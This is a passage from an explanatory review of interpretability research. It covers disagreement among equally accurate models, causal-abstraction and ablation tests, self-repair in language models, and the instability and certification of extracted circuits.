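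Dong and Rudin describe how such a trade-off could arise. Suppose people who have committed a crime before are more likely to reoffend, whatever their race or age, but courts are more likely to convict people who are young or black. Race, age and criminal record would then all carry information about the same hidden fact, whether a person has committed a crime before, and a model could predict well by relying mainly on any one of them.

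### Patterns in the world

Hancox-Li argues that the importance of such disagreement depends on what an explanation is meant to explain. It might be how the model behaves near one input, how it turns inputs into outputs in general, or how an input would have to change to produce a different outcome. These all concern the model alone, but people may also want an explanation to show how the model captures real patterns in the data, and through them something about the world.

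In that case, Hancox-Li argues, the explanation should hold across models. When equally accurate models give different explanations, their accuracy is no reason to prefer one explanation over another. Race may be unimportant in one good model of reoffending but important in another, so the first model is weak evidence about reoffending itself. If many good models agree, the argument from independent routes gives some reason to think that the pattern is real.

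Hancox-Li extends the argument beyond science. Engineers who want to improve a model need to know which patterns they can build on, so stability matters even to people who only want good predictions. People affected by a decision often take an explanation of it as a justification. If an applicant receives one explanation and never learns that 100 equally good models would have led to different ones, the applicant lacks relevant information.

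Having many equally accurate models also creates a *moral hazard*, because an organisation could choose the one with the most acceptable explanation, such as a model in which race appears unimportant. Hancox-Li cites an experiment on a model that decides whether to release defendants on bail. Participants found explanations of the model much more acceptable when they left out race and gender, although all the explanations matched its predictions about equally well. Some researchers welcome having many good models, because an expert can add further requirements without losing accuracy. Hancox-Li replies that this helps only if the requirements reflect reality rather than the organisation's concern for its reputation.

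Agreement among retrained models can mislead even when the aim is to learn about the world, because models trained on the same data aren't independent. Hancox-Li leaves open to what extent they count as even partly independent. Retraining on Dembinsky and colleagues' photographs, where the background usually matched the garment, would probably keep producing networks that used the background. Their agreement would reveal a pattern in those photographs rather than a fact about clothes.

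### When only one model is in question

Hancox-Li accepts that stability across models may not matter to someone who cares only about the current model's predictions. Many important questions are about only the current model. Suppose a lender has 100 equally accurate models, and the one it uses to reject an applicant relies heavily on postcode while the other 99 ignore it. A summary of all 100 would rank postcode near the bottom, and removing any one model would barely change the summary. But it would give a false explanation of why the lender rejected the applicant.

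Hancox-Li's concern about justification still applies, but it does not make the explanation of the lender's model less true. The lender can address the concern by also disclosing that equally accurate models would have relied on other features. Replacing the true explanation with a consensus across those models would conceal that the lender's model uses postcode.

The dispute over COMPAS, a risk-scoring system used in US courts, is also about one model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too, either directly or through related variables. Dong and Rudin object that another model might reproduce the scores equally well without race. They are right that fitting one model to the scores can't establish how COMPAS works. But the models in their experiment predict reoffending, not COMPAS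 scores, so the experiment doesn't show that such a model exists. Even if one existed, COMPAS might still use race. A direct test would compare the scores COMPAS gives to pairs of records that differ only in race, or in a variable that might stand in for it.

Sometimes an explanation needs to hold for a model that does not exist yet. Meyer, Ley and colleagues, in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, describe an applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for a rejection and sets out to earn more. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model on new data, and credit score becomes the main factor. The original explanation was true, but it is now a poor guide for the applicant. The applicant needed the explanation to stay the same after retraining, whether or not either model reflects a real pattern in who repays loans.

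Meyer and colleagues found that lenders can influence this through training. They trained networks on health and economic data to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median, then continued the training on slightly altered data. Without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the gradients changed by 0.201 on average, compared with 0.010 under the strongest penalty they report for this test. The penalty may have reduced the change partly by making the gradients themselves smaller, in which case the ranking of the features could still change.

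## Testing an explanation by intervening inside the model

Researchers can check whether a model responds to a change as an explanation predicts, instead of checking whether the explanation stays the same. Infidelity measures this for changes to the input, but it can't distinguish between two networks that always give the same output but compute it differently. To find out how a network computes its output, researchers have to change its intermediate values.

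The philosopher James Woodward gave the best-known justification for this kind of test in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In his account, one thing explains another only if the relation between them is *invariant*, meaning that it still holds when someone intervenes on the first. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one, so the reading does not explain the storm. Unlike invariance, which is a property of the system itself, the stability measures apply only to an explanation method's output.

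### Two networks that add three numbers

Suppose networks P and Q both output a + b + c. P first stores a + b and then adds c, while Q first stores b + c and then adds a. The gradient is (1, 1, 1) for every input in both networks, so it is perfectly stable. SHAP and integrated gradients also give both networks the same scores. No test of these attributions could show that the explanation "the network first adds a and b" is true of P and false of Q.

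Swapping the stored value can show whether a network that computes a + b + c stores a + b along the way. We run the network on (4, 5, 7) and copy the stored value, then run it on (1, 2, 3) with the copied value in place of its own. Network P stored 4 + 5 = 9, so it outputs 9 + 3 = 12, as the hypothesis "it stores a + b" predicts. Network Q stored 5 + 7 = 12, so it outputs 1 + 12 = 13.

The example is adapted from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which copies the value from (4, 5, 6) instead. With that input, Q would store 11 and also output 12, so the swap would not distinguish the networks. The outputs are equal whenever a and c change by the same amount between the two inputs. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, this happens in 6.7 per cent of swaps. One random swap will therefore usually expose the false hypothesis, and Geiger and colleagues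 require a match for every pair of inputs.

They also show that attributions to internal units don't identify which inputs each unit combines. Their network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, with one unit storing 3 + 4 and another storing 5 + 2. Integrated gradients gives each unit a score of 7, which correctly measures its contribution to the total of 14, even though the two units combine different inputs.

Probing can also mislead by finding a value that the network does not use. In another of their networks, one unit holds a + b and a second holds a + b + c, but only the second feeds the output. A probe can read a + b perfectly from the first unit. Yet copying that unit's value from a run on (4, 5, 7) into a run on (1, 2, 3) leaves the output at 6. If the network used the value, the output would rise to 12.

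### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and measure the effect on the output. Later layers still need some value in its place, so researchers have to choose a replacement. *Zero ablation* uses zero, *mean ablation* uses the component's average value over many inputs, and *resampling ablation* uses its value on another input chosen at random.

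The choice matters even in network P. If the inputs are random digits, a + b averages 9, and ablating the stored value changes the output as follows:

| Replacement | Change at (1, 2, 3) | Change at (4, 5, 7) | Average size of the change over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | −9 | 9.0 |
| Average value | +6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Value from a random input | −3 to +15 | −9 to +9 | 4.6 |

At (4, 5, 7), the stored value supplies 9 of the 16, but mean ablation has no effect because the average happens to equal the value it replaces. As with baselines for attributions, the choice of replacement determines what the ablation measures.

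In larger networks, a replacement can also create a state that no input produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that is positive after an opening double quote and negative after a single one. If both kinds of quote are equally common, the unit's average is near zero, which represents neither. Resampling uses only values that the component actually takes, but the results vary with the draw. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) took replacements from 15 other prompts and found that single draws had very different effects, although their average did remove the component's contribution.

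Researchers who study circuits often choose the second input deliberately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes running the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information, then swapping one component's activation between the two in a third run. *Noising* puts the corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. *Denoising* puts the clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient.

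Noising and denoising can give opposite impressions of the same component. Suppose a model answers yes if either of two components detects a name, and both do in the clean prompt. Noising one component does not change the answer, but denoising one restores it. If the model instead needs both detections, noising either component changes the answer, but denoising only one does not restore it.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

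The swap that separated P from Q is an *interchange intervention*. *Causal abstraction* uses such swaps to define when a simple algorithm is true of a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules for computing them. A test has five steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as an algorithm with named intermediate results, such as s = a + b followed by s + c.
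2. Choose the place in the network that supposedly holds each intermediate result. This pairing is the *alignment*.
3. Run the network on a *source* input and copy the activations at that place.
4. Run the network on a *base* input, paste in the copied activations, and let the later layers compute the output from them.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

If the outputs match for every combination of inputs and intermediate results, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

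In one example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesised algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The answer is False for triangle, triangle, triangle, square, where only the first pair matches, and for square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where only the second does. But if the result for the first pair is copied from the second input into the first, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm predicts True. To pass, the network has to answer True when the same result is copied inside it, even though it answers False for each input alone. With three possible shapes, there are 6,561 ways to swap one of the intermediate results and 531,441 ways to swap both. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that passes every time.

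Another of their examples fails this test. A network computes max(x₁, x₂) for positive inputs, using units that hold relu(x₁ − x₂), relu(x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and outputs half their sum. They reduce the network to an algorithm that checks which input is larger and then copies that input, and they call this algorithm an abstraction of the network. It gives the right output for every input. But suppose we copy the values of the first two units from a run on (0.99, 1.00) into a run on (1.00, 0.99). In the algorithm, this sets the result of the comparison to "the second input is larger", so the algorithm outputs 0.99, while the network outputs (0 + 0.01 + 1.99)/2 = 1.00.

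The network adds the size of the gap between the inputs to their sum and halves the result, never using information about which input is larger. An algorithm that does the same matches the network under every such swap. An algorithm that relies on which input is larger gives the same outputs on ordinary inputs, so only an intervention can show which algorithm the network uses.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is 6.7 per cent for network Q under the hypothesis that Q stores a + b. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large language models as aiming for approximate abstraction, which this share can measure. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to compare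 the faithfulness of rival accounts of which two numbers the language model GPT-2 small adds first when it sums three. If the base and the source are always the same input, the measure is the same as ordinary accuracy, so the informative swaps are those between different inputs.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A version of BERT was right about 88 per cent of the time on sentences with complicated uses of "every", "some", "no" and "not", and an older type of network was right 46 per cent of the time. They hypothesised that BERT works out how matching phrases are related and combines the results, as a logician would.

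The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly, tried swaps on all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group in which every swap matched the algorithm. For nearly every step of the algorithm, they found a sizeable group for BERT and a much smaller one for the other network. They also required each group to contain at least one swap that should change the answer, because swaps at an irrelevant location always match the algorithm when the answer should stay the same. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases at almost every location tested in BERT, but swaps showed that BERT used it at only a few. Part of each result may be due to the researchers searching many locations and reporting the best.

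### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks whether the model's behaviour survives changes that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. Gao and colleagues summarise it as two requirements. Activations that have the same meaning under the hypothesis must be interchangeable, and the value of any component that is irrelevant under the hypothesis must be replaceable with any value that component takes on ordinary data.

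If a network stores a + b, swapping its stored values between the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 7) should not change its output, since a + b is 3 in both. Copying the stored value from the second input into the first leaves P's output at 6 but raises Q's to 8, because Q's copied value is 0 + 7, to which it adds 1. Causal scrubbing is thus a kind of stability test, except that the hypothesis determines which changes should make no difference.

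The method can pass a hypothesis that is too strong. If the hypothesis is that P stores all three numbers, two inputs count as equivalent only if they are identical, so each replacement is the same as the original value and the test cannot fail. An interchange intervention exposes the mistake. If the output depended only on a record of all three numbers, copying that record from (4, 5, 7) would give 16, but P gives 12.

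### When later layers compensate

Even a true explanation can seem to fail an ablation test, because removing a component may change how the rest of the network behaves. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers carry information between words and feed-forward layers process each word separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score for every possible next word.

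McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of layers in a language model with 7 billion weights, using factual prompts such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's *direct effect* is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. Its *total effect* is how much that score falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

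In the examples they show, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, which they call the *Hydra effect*. Some feed-forward layers that had been lowering the score also did so less. Suppose one attention layer adds 5 to the score, a later one adds 1 and a feed-forward layer subtracts 2, for a total of 4. If the first layer is ablated, the later one might add 3 and the feed-forward layer subtract only 1, for a total of 2. The first layer's direct effect is the 5 it added, and its total effect is the drop of 2 in the score, from 4 to 2.

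Both numbers are correct. The direct effect supports the claim that the layer supplied most of the evidence for the answer in the intact network, and the total effect shows that the network can partly compensate when the layer is ablated. A small total effect therefore does not show that the layer contributed little in the intact network. Repeating the ablation with other replacement values would not correct this misreading if the later layers compensate each time.

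In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same behaviour in models of several families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts the model overcorrected, so ablation could make a head that supported the answer seem to oppose it.

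They trace part of the repair to a step that rescales the running total before the model computes its scores. If two contributions at right angles have lengths 3 and 4, the total has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the second contribution to 0.8. Without the first contribution, the second would have length 1 after rescaling. This kind of repair needs no backup component, because removing a large contribution makes all the others count for more.

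### Circuit scores and the method of ablation

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the remaining components still produce the behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the resulting scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor differences in the ablation method. A score therefore reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

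Network P shows how this can happen. Suppose someone proposes a circuit that passes on c but leaves out the stored sum. According to the table above, its average error is 9.0 with zero ablation, 4.6 with resampling and 3.3 with mean ablation. Mean ablation gives the lowest error because the average is a good estimate of the missing value. At (4, 5, 7) the average equals the missing value, so the incomplete circuit appears perfect.

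Researchers testing a circuit also have to decide how much of the rest of the network to leave intact. Makou and colleagues compared two options in models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the connections in the circuit, while *source-level* evaluation also keeps every other outgoing connection from the components where those connections start. Source-level evaluation raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A claim that particular connections produce the behaviour needs the edge-level result, because the source-level test keeps connections that the circuit leaves out.

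### The dispute over subspaces

Networks often spread one quantity over several neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network in which two neurons represent two inputs in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. Swapping either neuron alone would alter the representation of both inputs, so a researcher has to rotate the axes, swap one rotated coordinate and rotate back. *Distributed alignment search* automates this by adjusting the rotation so that the network's output after a swap matches the hypothesised algorithm's output as often as possible.

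Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warn that a direction found in this way can have the predicted effect by activating a pathway the network does not normally use. For example, a network might have three hidden units that hold (x, 0, x) for an input x, and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries x through.

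For x = 1 the units hold (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 they hold (5, 0, 5). Copying only the component along the diagonal between the first two units from the second case into the first changes the units to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction stored x. The same swap works for every pair of inputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. Yet neither of these two units carries x to the output in normal operation, because the output ignores the first and the second is normally zero. The swap changes the output by using the value of x in the first unit to alter the second.

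Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They also argued that the illusions reported in real models came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments. If they are right, the problem may be rarer than the warning suggests, but the three-unit network still shows that an explanation can score perfectly and be wrong about the route.

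Two further checks would catch the error in this network. One is to swap the units one at a time, which has an effect only for the third unit. The other is to compare the patched activations with those on ordinary inputs. The second unit is 2 after patching but always 0 on ordinary inputs.

### Alignments that fit any algorithm

A flexible enough alignment can make a false hypothesis pass without any unusual activations. For example, network Q stores b + c, but the alignment can be placed at its input instead. The input (a, b, c) can be described by the three numbers a + b, b and c, which contain the same information. Copying a + b from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) then sets a + b to 9 and keeps b = 2 and c = 3, so a becomes 7. Q receives (7, 2, 3) and outputs 12, as predicted by the hypothesis that Q first computes a + b, even though only the alignment computed that sum.

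Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a far more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If alignments can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm can count as an abstraction of any network. They also trained such alignments on language models with random weights, using *indirect object identification*, a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Although these models could not do the task, the alignments reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

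This result does not undermine swaps of whole stored values, like the one that separated P from Q, because no trained map came between the hypothesis and the network. But it makes a high score hard to interpret unless researchers also report how flexible their alignment was. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) states that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular alignment. The control that Heap and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders, a copy of the model with random weights, would also show how much of an alignment's score comes from its flexibility.

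### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make true explanations easier to find by training transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models learned to write Python code, which involves simple choices such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each of 20 such choices, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other unit was fixed at its average value. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

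The quote circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote and another records its type. An attention head then finds the quote and copies its type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues also checked that their circuits were necessary as well as sufficient by ablating only the circuits, and the models' performance on the tasks collapsed.

Their best evidence comes from a prediction about new inputs. One model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. According to its circuit, the model estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A very long nested list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close it with only one bracket. The complete model made this mistake. It also closed a simple list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained unmatched ones.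 A false account of the circuit would have been unlikely to predict these particular errors.

The circuits did not fully meet either requirement of causal scrubbing. Units that supposedly had the same meaning on two inputs were interchangeable on only some tasks. One reason is that some units carry information in the exact size of their values, such as whether the text is outside a list, inside one or inside two. It was also much harder to replace the values of the supposedly irrelevant units with values from random inputs than with their averages.

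Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look too good, because unnatural activations should usually harm performance. Network P is a counterexample, since mean ablation gave its incomplete circuit a smaller error than resampling did. Gao and colleagues also rescaled the outputs of their pruned models to improve the scores, but were unsure whether this was justified.

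But mean ablation can also be stricter than patching between paired prompts. In one task, the two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so swapping activations between them left the name intact. A circuit could then omit the part that copies the name and still score well. Mean ablation removes the name, which reveals the omission.

### Certifying the score

Even with all these choices fixed, a score based on a few thousand swaps is only an estimate. Researchers tend to check results as they arrive and stop when they seem good enough, which makes an ordinary margin of error too small. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides margins that remain valid however often someone checks. With 5,000 swaps and 95 per cent confidence, a standard formula gives a margin of about 0.019 if the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance, while the simpler of the paper's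 two methods gives 0.046. The other method adapts to how much the results vary and often gives a much smaller margin.

Each certificate applies to a stated set of inputs and a stated way of choosing interventions. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a digit classifier that kept some of the 512 units in one of its layers. Each test swapped a random selection of the kept units between two images and compared the predictions of the original and simplified networks. These are the shares of matching predictions for versions with 256 units:

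| How the units were chosen | Each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Each unit swapped with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most variable units | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| At random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With mild swaps, the method needed only 64 tests to certify that the version that kept the units that varied most matched the original at least 90 per cent of the time. With heavier swaps, none of the 12 simplified networks reached that level. Keeping a random half of the units also scored 0.954 with mild swaps, so a score above 0.9 does not show that the kept units are the ones that matter.

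Asiaee also tested circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The measure was how much of the model's preference for the right name returns when the circuit's activations from a clean prompt replace those from a corrupted one:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A circuit of three attention heads recovered 96.4 per cent, and a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2 per cent. Recovery this high is evidence that the heads matter, but gives little reason to prefer one circuit to the other as an account of the mechanism. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies an estimate but cannot establish that the explanation captures the right causal structure.

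### What should stay the same across interventions

Intervention results can be as fragile as attributions. Lee and colleagues complain that the same intervention on a feature often has different effects on similar inputs, and that several different features can seem to control the same behaviour. They want interpretations to identify a stable causal unit with predictable effects and clear conditions for failure.

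This does not mean that every intervention should produce the same score. Zero and mean ablation replace a value with different numbers, so their effects ought to differ. What should remain stable is the agreement between the predicted output and the actual one. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hypothesis that the network stores a + b makes these predictions:

| Change to the stored value | Predicted output | Network P | Network Q |
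|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Set to the average, 9 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Copy from (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Copy from (3, 0, 7) | 6 | 6 | 8 |

P's output ranges from 3 to 12, but the hypothesis is right every time. A researcher who has tried only one kind of replacement, one set of source inputs or one strength of swap does not know whether the agreement extends to the others.

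A true explanation may still fail under extreme interventions. Woodward allows for this because, on his account, a relation can be invariant over a limited range. The law that a spring's pull is proportional to its extension explains how the spring behaves, even though the law fails if someone stretches the spring too far. For the simplified digit classifier, this would mean reporting both the 0.990 for mild swaps and the 0.689 for heavier ones, so that readers know how far they can rely on it.

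## When the same method finds different circuits

When researchers repeat a circuit extraction on slightly different prompts, they often get a different set of components, even though they often speak of "the" circuit for a task. The new circuit may be a mistake, a second correct description of the same computation, or a sign that the network handles the new prompts differently.

### How researchers extract a circuit

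A language model such as GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections between its attention heads, feed-forward layers, input and output. Most automated methods reduce these to a circuit in three steps:

1. Score each connection on each prompt. The exact score is the change in the output when the connection carries its value from a corrupted prompt instead of the clean one.
2. Average each connection's scores over a dataset of prompts.
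3. Keep the connections with the highest averages and discard the rest.

Exact scores require a separate run of the model for every connection and prompt, so most researchers estimate them. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted values by the gradient. Its variant EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted states, much as integrated gradients does for inputs. Another method, ACDC, removes connections one after another instead of averaging separate scores, and restores any whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold.

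Pruning can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference between circuits. Suppose four connections have average scores of 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 0.5, and a researcher keeps the top two. If a new sample of prompts swaps the 3.1 and the 3.0, the old and new circuits share only one of the three connections that appear in either. Their Jaccard index is 0.33, although no score changed by more than 0.1.

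### A hundred resampled datasets

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard traced this variation through each step. They first computed exact scores for connections in GPT-2 small. A typical connection's score still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its average. With EAP, which approximates these scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

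A connection can matter more on one prompt than on another, so variation in the exact scores is not an error. The average can still be reliable. If the standard deviation is half the average, the mean over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5 per cent of the average. But connections whose averages are within a few per cent of the cut-off can still enter or leave the circuit with each new sample.

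The researchers then extracted whole circuits with EAP-IG from GPT-2 small and from two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. They used three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year. For each task they made 100 bootstrap samples, which means drawing prompts from the original dataset at random and allowing repeats. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. *Circuit error* is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

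| Change to the prompts | Average circuit error | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.440 | 0.561 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.300 | 0.790 |
| Paraphrases | 0.150 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72 per cent of their connections. Circuits from the Llama models varied more than those from GPT-2 small. The researchers did not paraphrase the verb task, on which the circuits from one Llama model had errors of about 0.75, so the rows are not fully comparable. Omitting that task may partly explain the low error for paraphrases.

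Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In the year task, the method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the same Llama model under different settings. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat this instability as a defect in how researchers report circuits. A circuit is meant to describe a behaviour in general, but one extraction from one dataset does not show how much the result depends on that dataset. They want researchers to report how circuits vary over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, since some of it may come from small samples and approximate scores.

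Their results also illustrate how a circuit could pass such a test without being true. For indirect object identification in one Llama model, two settings gave the same six connections (a Jaccard index of 1). That circuit's output differed from the model's on 69 or 82 per cent of prompts, depending on the ablation method. If circuits get 44 per cent of answers wrong on average, the differences between them may reflect the extraction method more than the model.

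### Different circuits that work equally well

Makou and colleagues asked whether the differences between more accurate circuits mattered. They used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contained a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and the model had to copy the next word. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a mixture. They ran ACDC on three independent samples for each model in each of these five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

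The circuits seemed specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. The gap was statistically reliable but small compared with the variation within a band. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them.

The circuits did almost as well on the other conditions as on their own. In the largest model, average accuracy was 88 per cent on a circuit's own condition and 86 per cent on the others, and the gap was no more than about three percentage points in any model. But transfer was uneven. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72 per cent on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rare words had more connections. In a second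 set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, this asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million weights. Connections found in all five recovered 71 per cent in the smallest model and only 14 per cent in the largest. The circuits therefore do not all contain one complete mechanism. In the largest model, the connections shared by every circuit are not enough to do the task, and different circuits complete it with different connections.

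The shared connections include a known copying mechanism. One kind of attention head attends to the preceding word, and heads in later layers use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the correct answer belonged to the strict core.

The strict core also accounts for the 85-point gap between edge-level and source-level evaluation. In the largest model, its accuracy was about 12 per cent with only its own connections active, but the looser source-level test made it look complete, at about 97 per cent.

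Some of the other evidence for a single mechanism is weaker. Makou and colleagues added "band-specific" connections to the strict core and found that these connections helped other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as their own. But the added accuracy equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, while connections found in only one condition reportedly add almost nothing. The added set therefore seems to include connections that several bands share, which would help those bands too. Interchange interventions between bands worked almost perfectly in the four larger models, but in two of these they worked best at the last layer, where a swap may just transfer a finished answer.

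A transfer test is informative only if it can fail when the mechanisms differ, so Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. Depending on the first symbol of the prompt, a small transformer had to copy from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table. In six trained models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on feed-forward layers. The average Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. When circuits were transferred across rules, accuracy fell to 58 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. The method can therefore distinguish two clearly separate mechanisms, but it may miss a subtler difference.

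Circuits with equal accuracy can also behave differently on particular prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. But two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. At the accuracies of these circuits, unrelated errors would produce about 79 to 92 per cent agreement, nearly the observed range.

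*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For circuits extracted from one model on one task with different but defensible settings, kappa was 0.015. The circuits were structurally more alike than random circuits of the same size, but the paper concludes that they were functionally uncorrelated and rejects the idea that they are one mechanism in different forms. This result is compatible with that of Makou and colleagues, because circuits can succeed equally often and still fail on different prompts, so equal accuracy is not enough for a researcher who wants to predict the model's mistakes.

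### Voting on each component

If components near the cut-off cause the instability, one remedy is to keep only components that appear in many extractions. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run the extraction on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a component as in the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and as out if more than τ exclude it. They abstain on the rest and leave them out of the circuit. A statistical correction accounts for the error in estimating these shares from a limited number of runs.

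The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. For τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the formula gives log 0.6 / log 0.9 = 4.85, so r is 4.

An edit can affect a run only if the run keeps the edited example. With four edited examples, a run deletes all of them with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, so the edits can change at most 34.4 per cent of the votes. A component with more than 90 per cent of the votes therefore retains more than 55.6 per cent, still a majority. With five edits, its share could fall to 49 per cent.

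Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but their proof guarantees only that the outcome of the majority vote on each certified component stays the same. A component with 91 per cent of the votes could drop to 57 per cent after four edits. It would still have a majority, but rerunning the procedure with the same threshold would no longer certify it.

The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, not changes to the scoring method or the kind of ablation, and it does not concern faithfulness. If an extraction method always selected the same components, whatever the data, those components would win every vote. If every photograph of a crocodile also showed water, components that detect water could be certified too.

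High radii can be easy to obtain. For the language tasks, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts and deletion probabilities of up to 0.99, and reported radii of up to 59. At 0.99, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37 per cent of runs keep none (0.99¹⁰⁰). Editing many prompts has little effect on the vote because most runs would have deleted those prompts anyway.

The certified circuits were usually smaller than ordinary ones and at least as accurate. In this table, the size is the share of components that a circuit retains at its best accuracy, and the components are channels for the image classifier and connections for GPT-2 small:

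| Test | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit: accuracy, size | Certified circuit: accuracy, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.78 | 0.83, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.34 |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.94, 0.34 |
| Indirect object identification | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.13 |
| Completing a span of years | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.01 |

On the language tasks, voting removed many connections without losing accuracy. Anani and colleagues chose the best τ and p for each of these tasks, so the gains may be somewhat smaller with settings fixed in advance.

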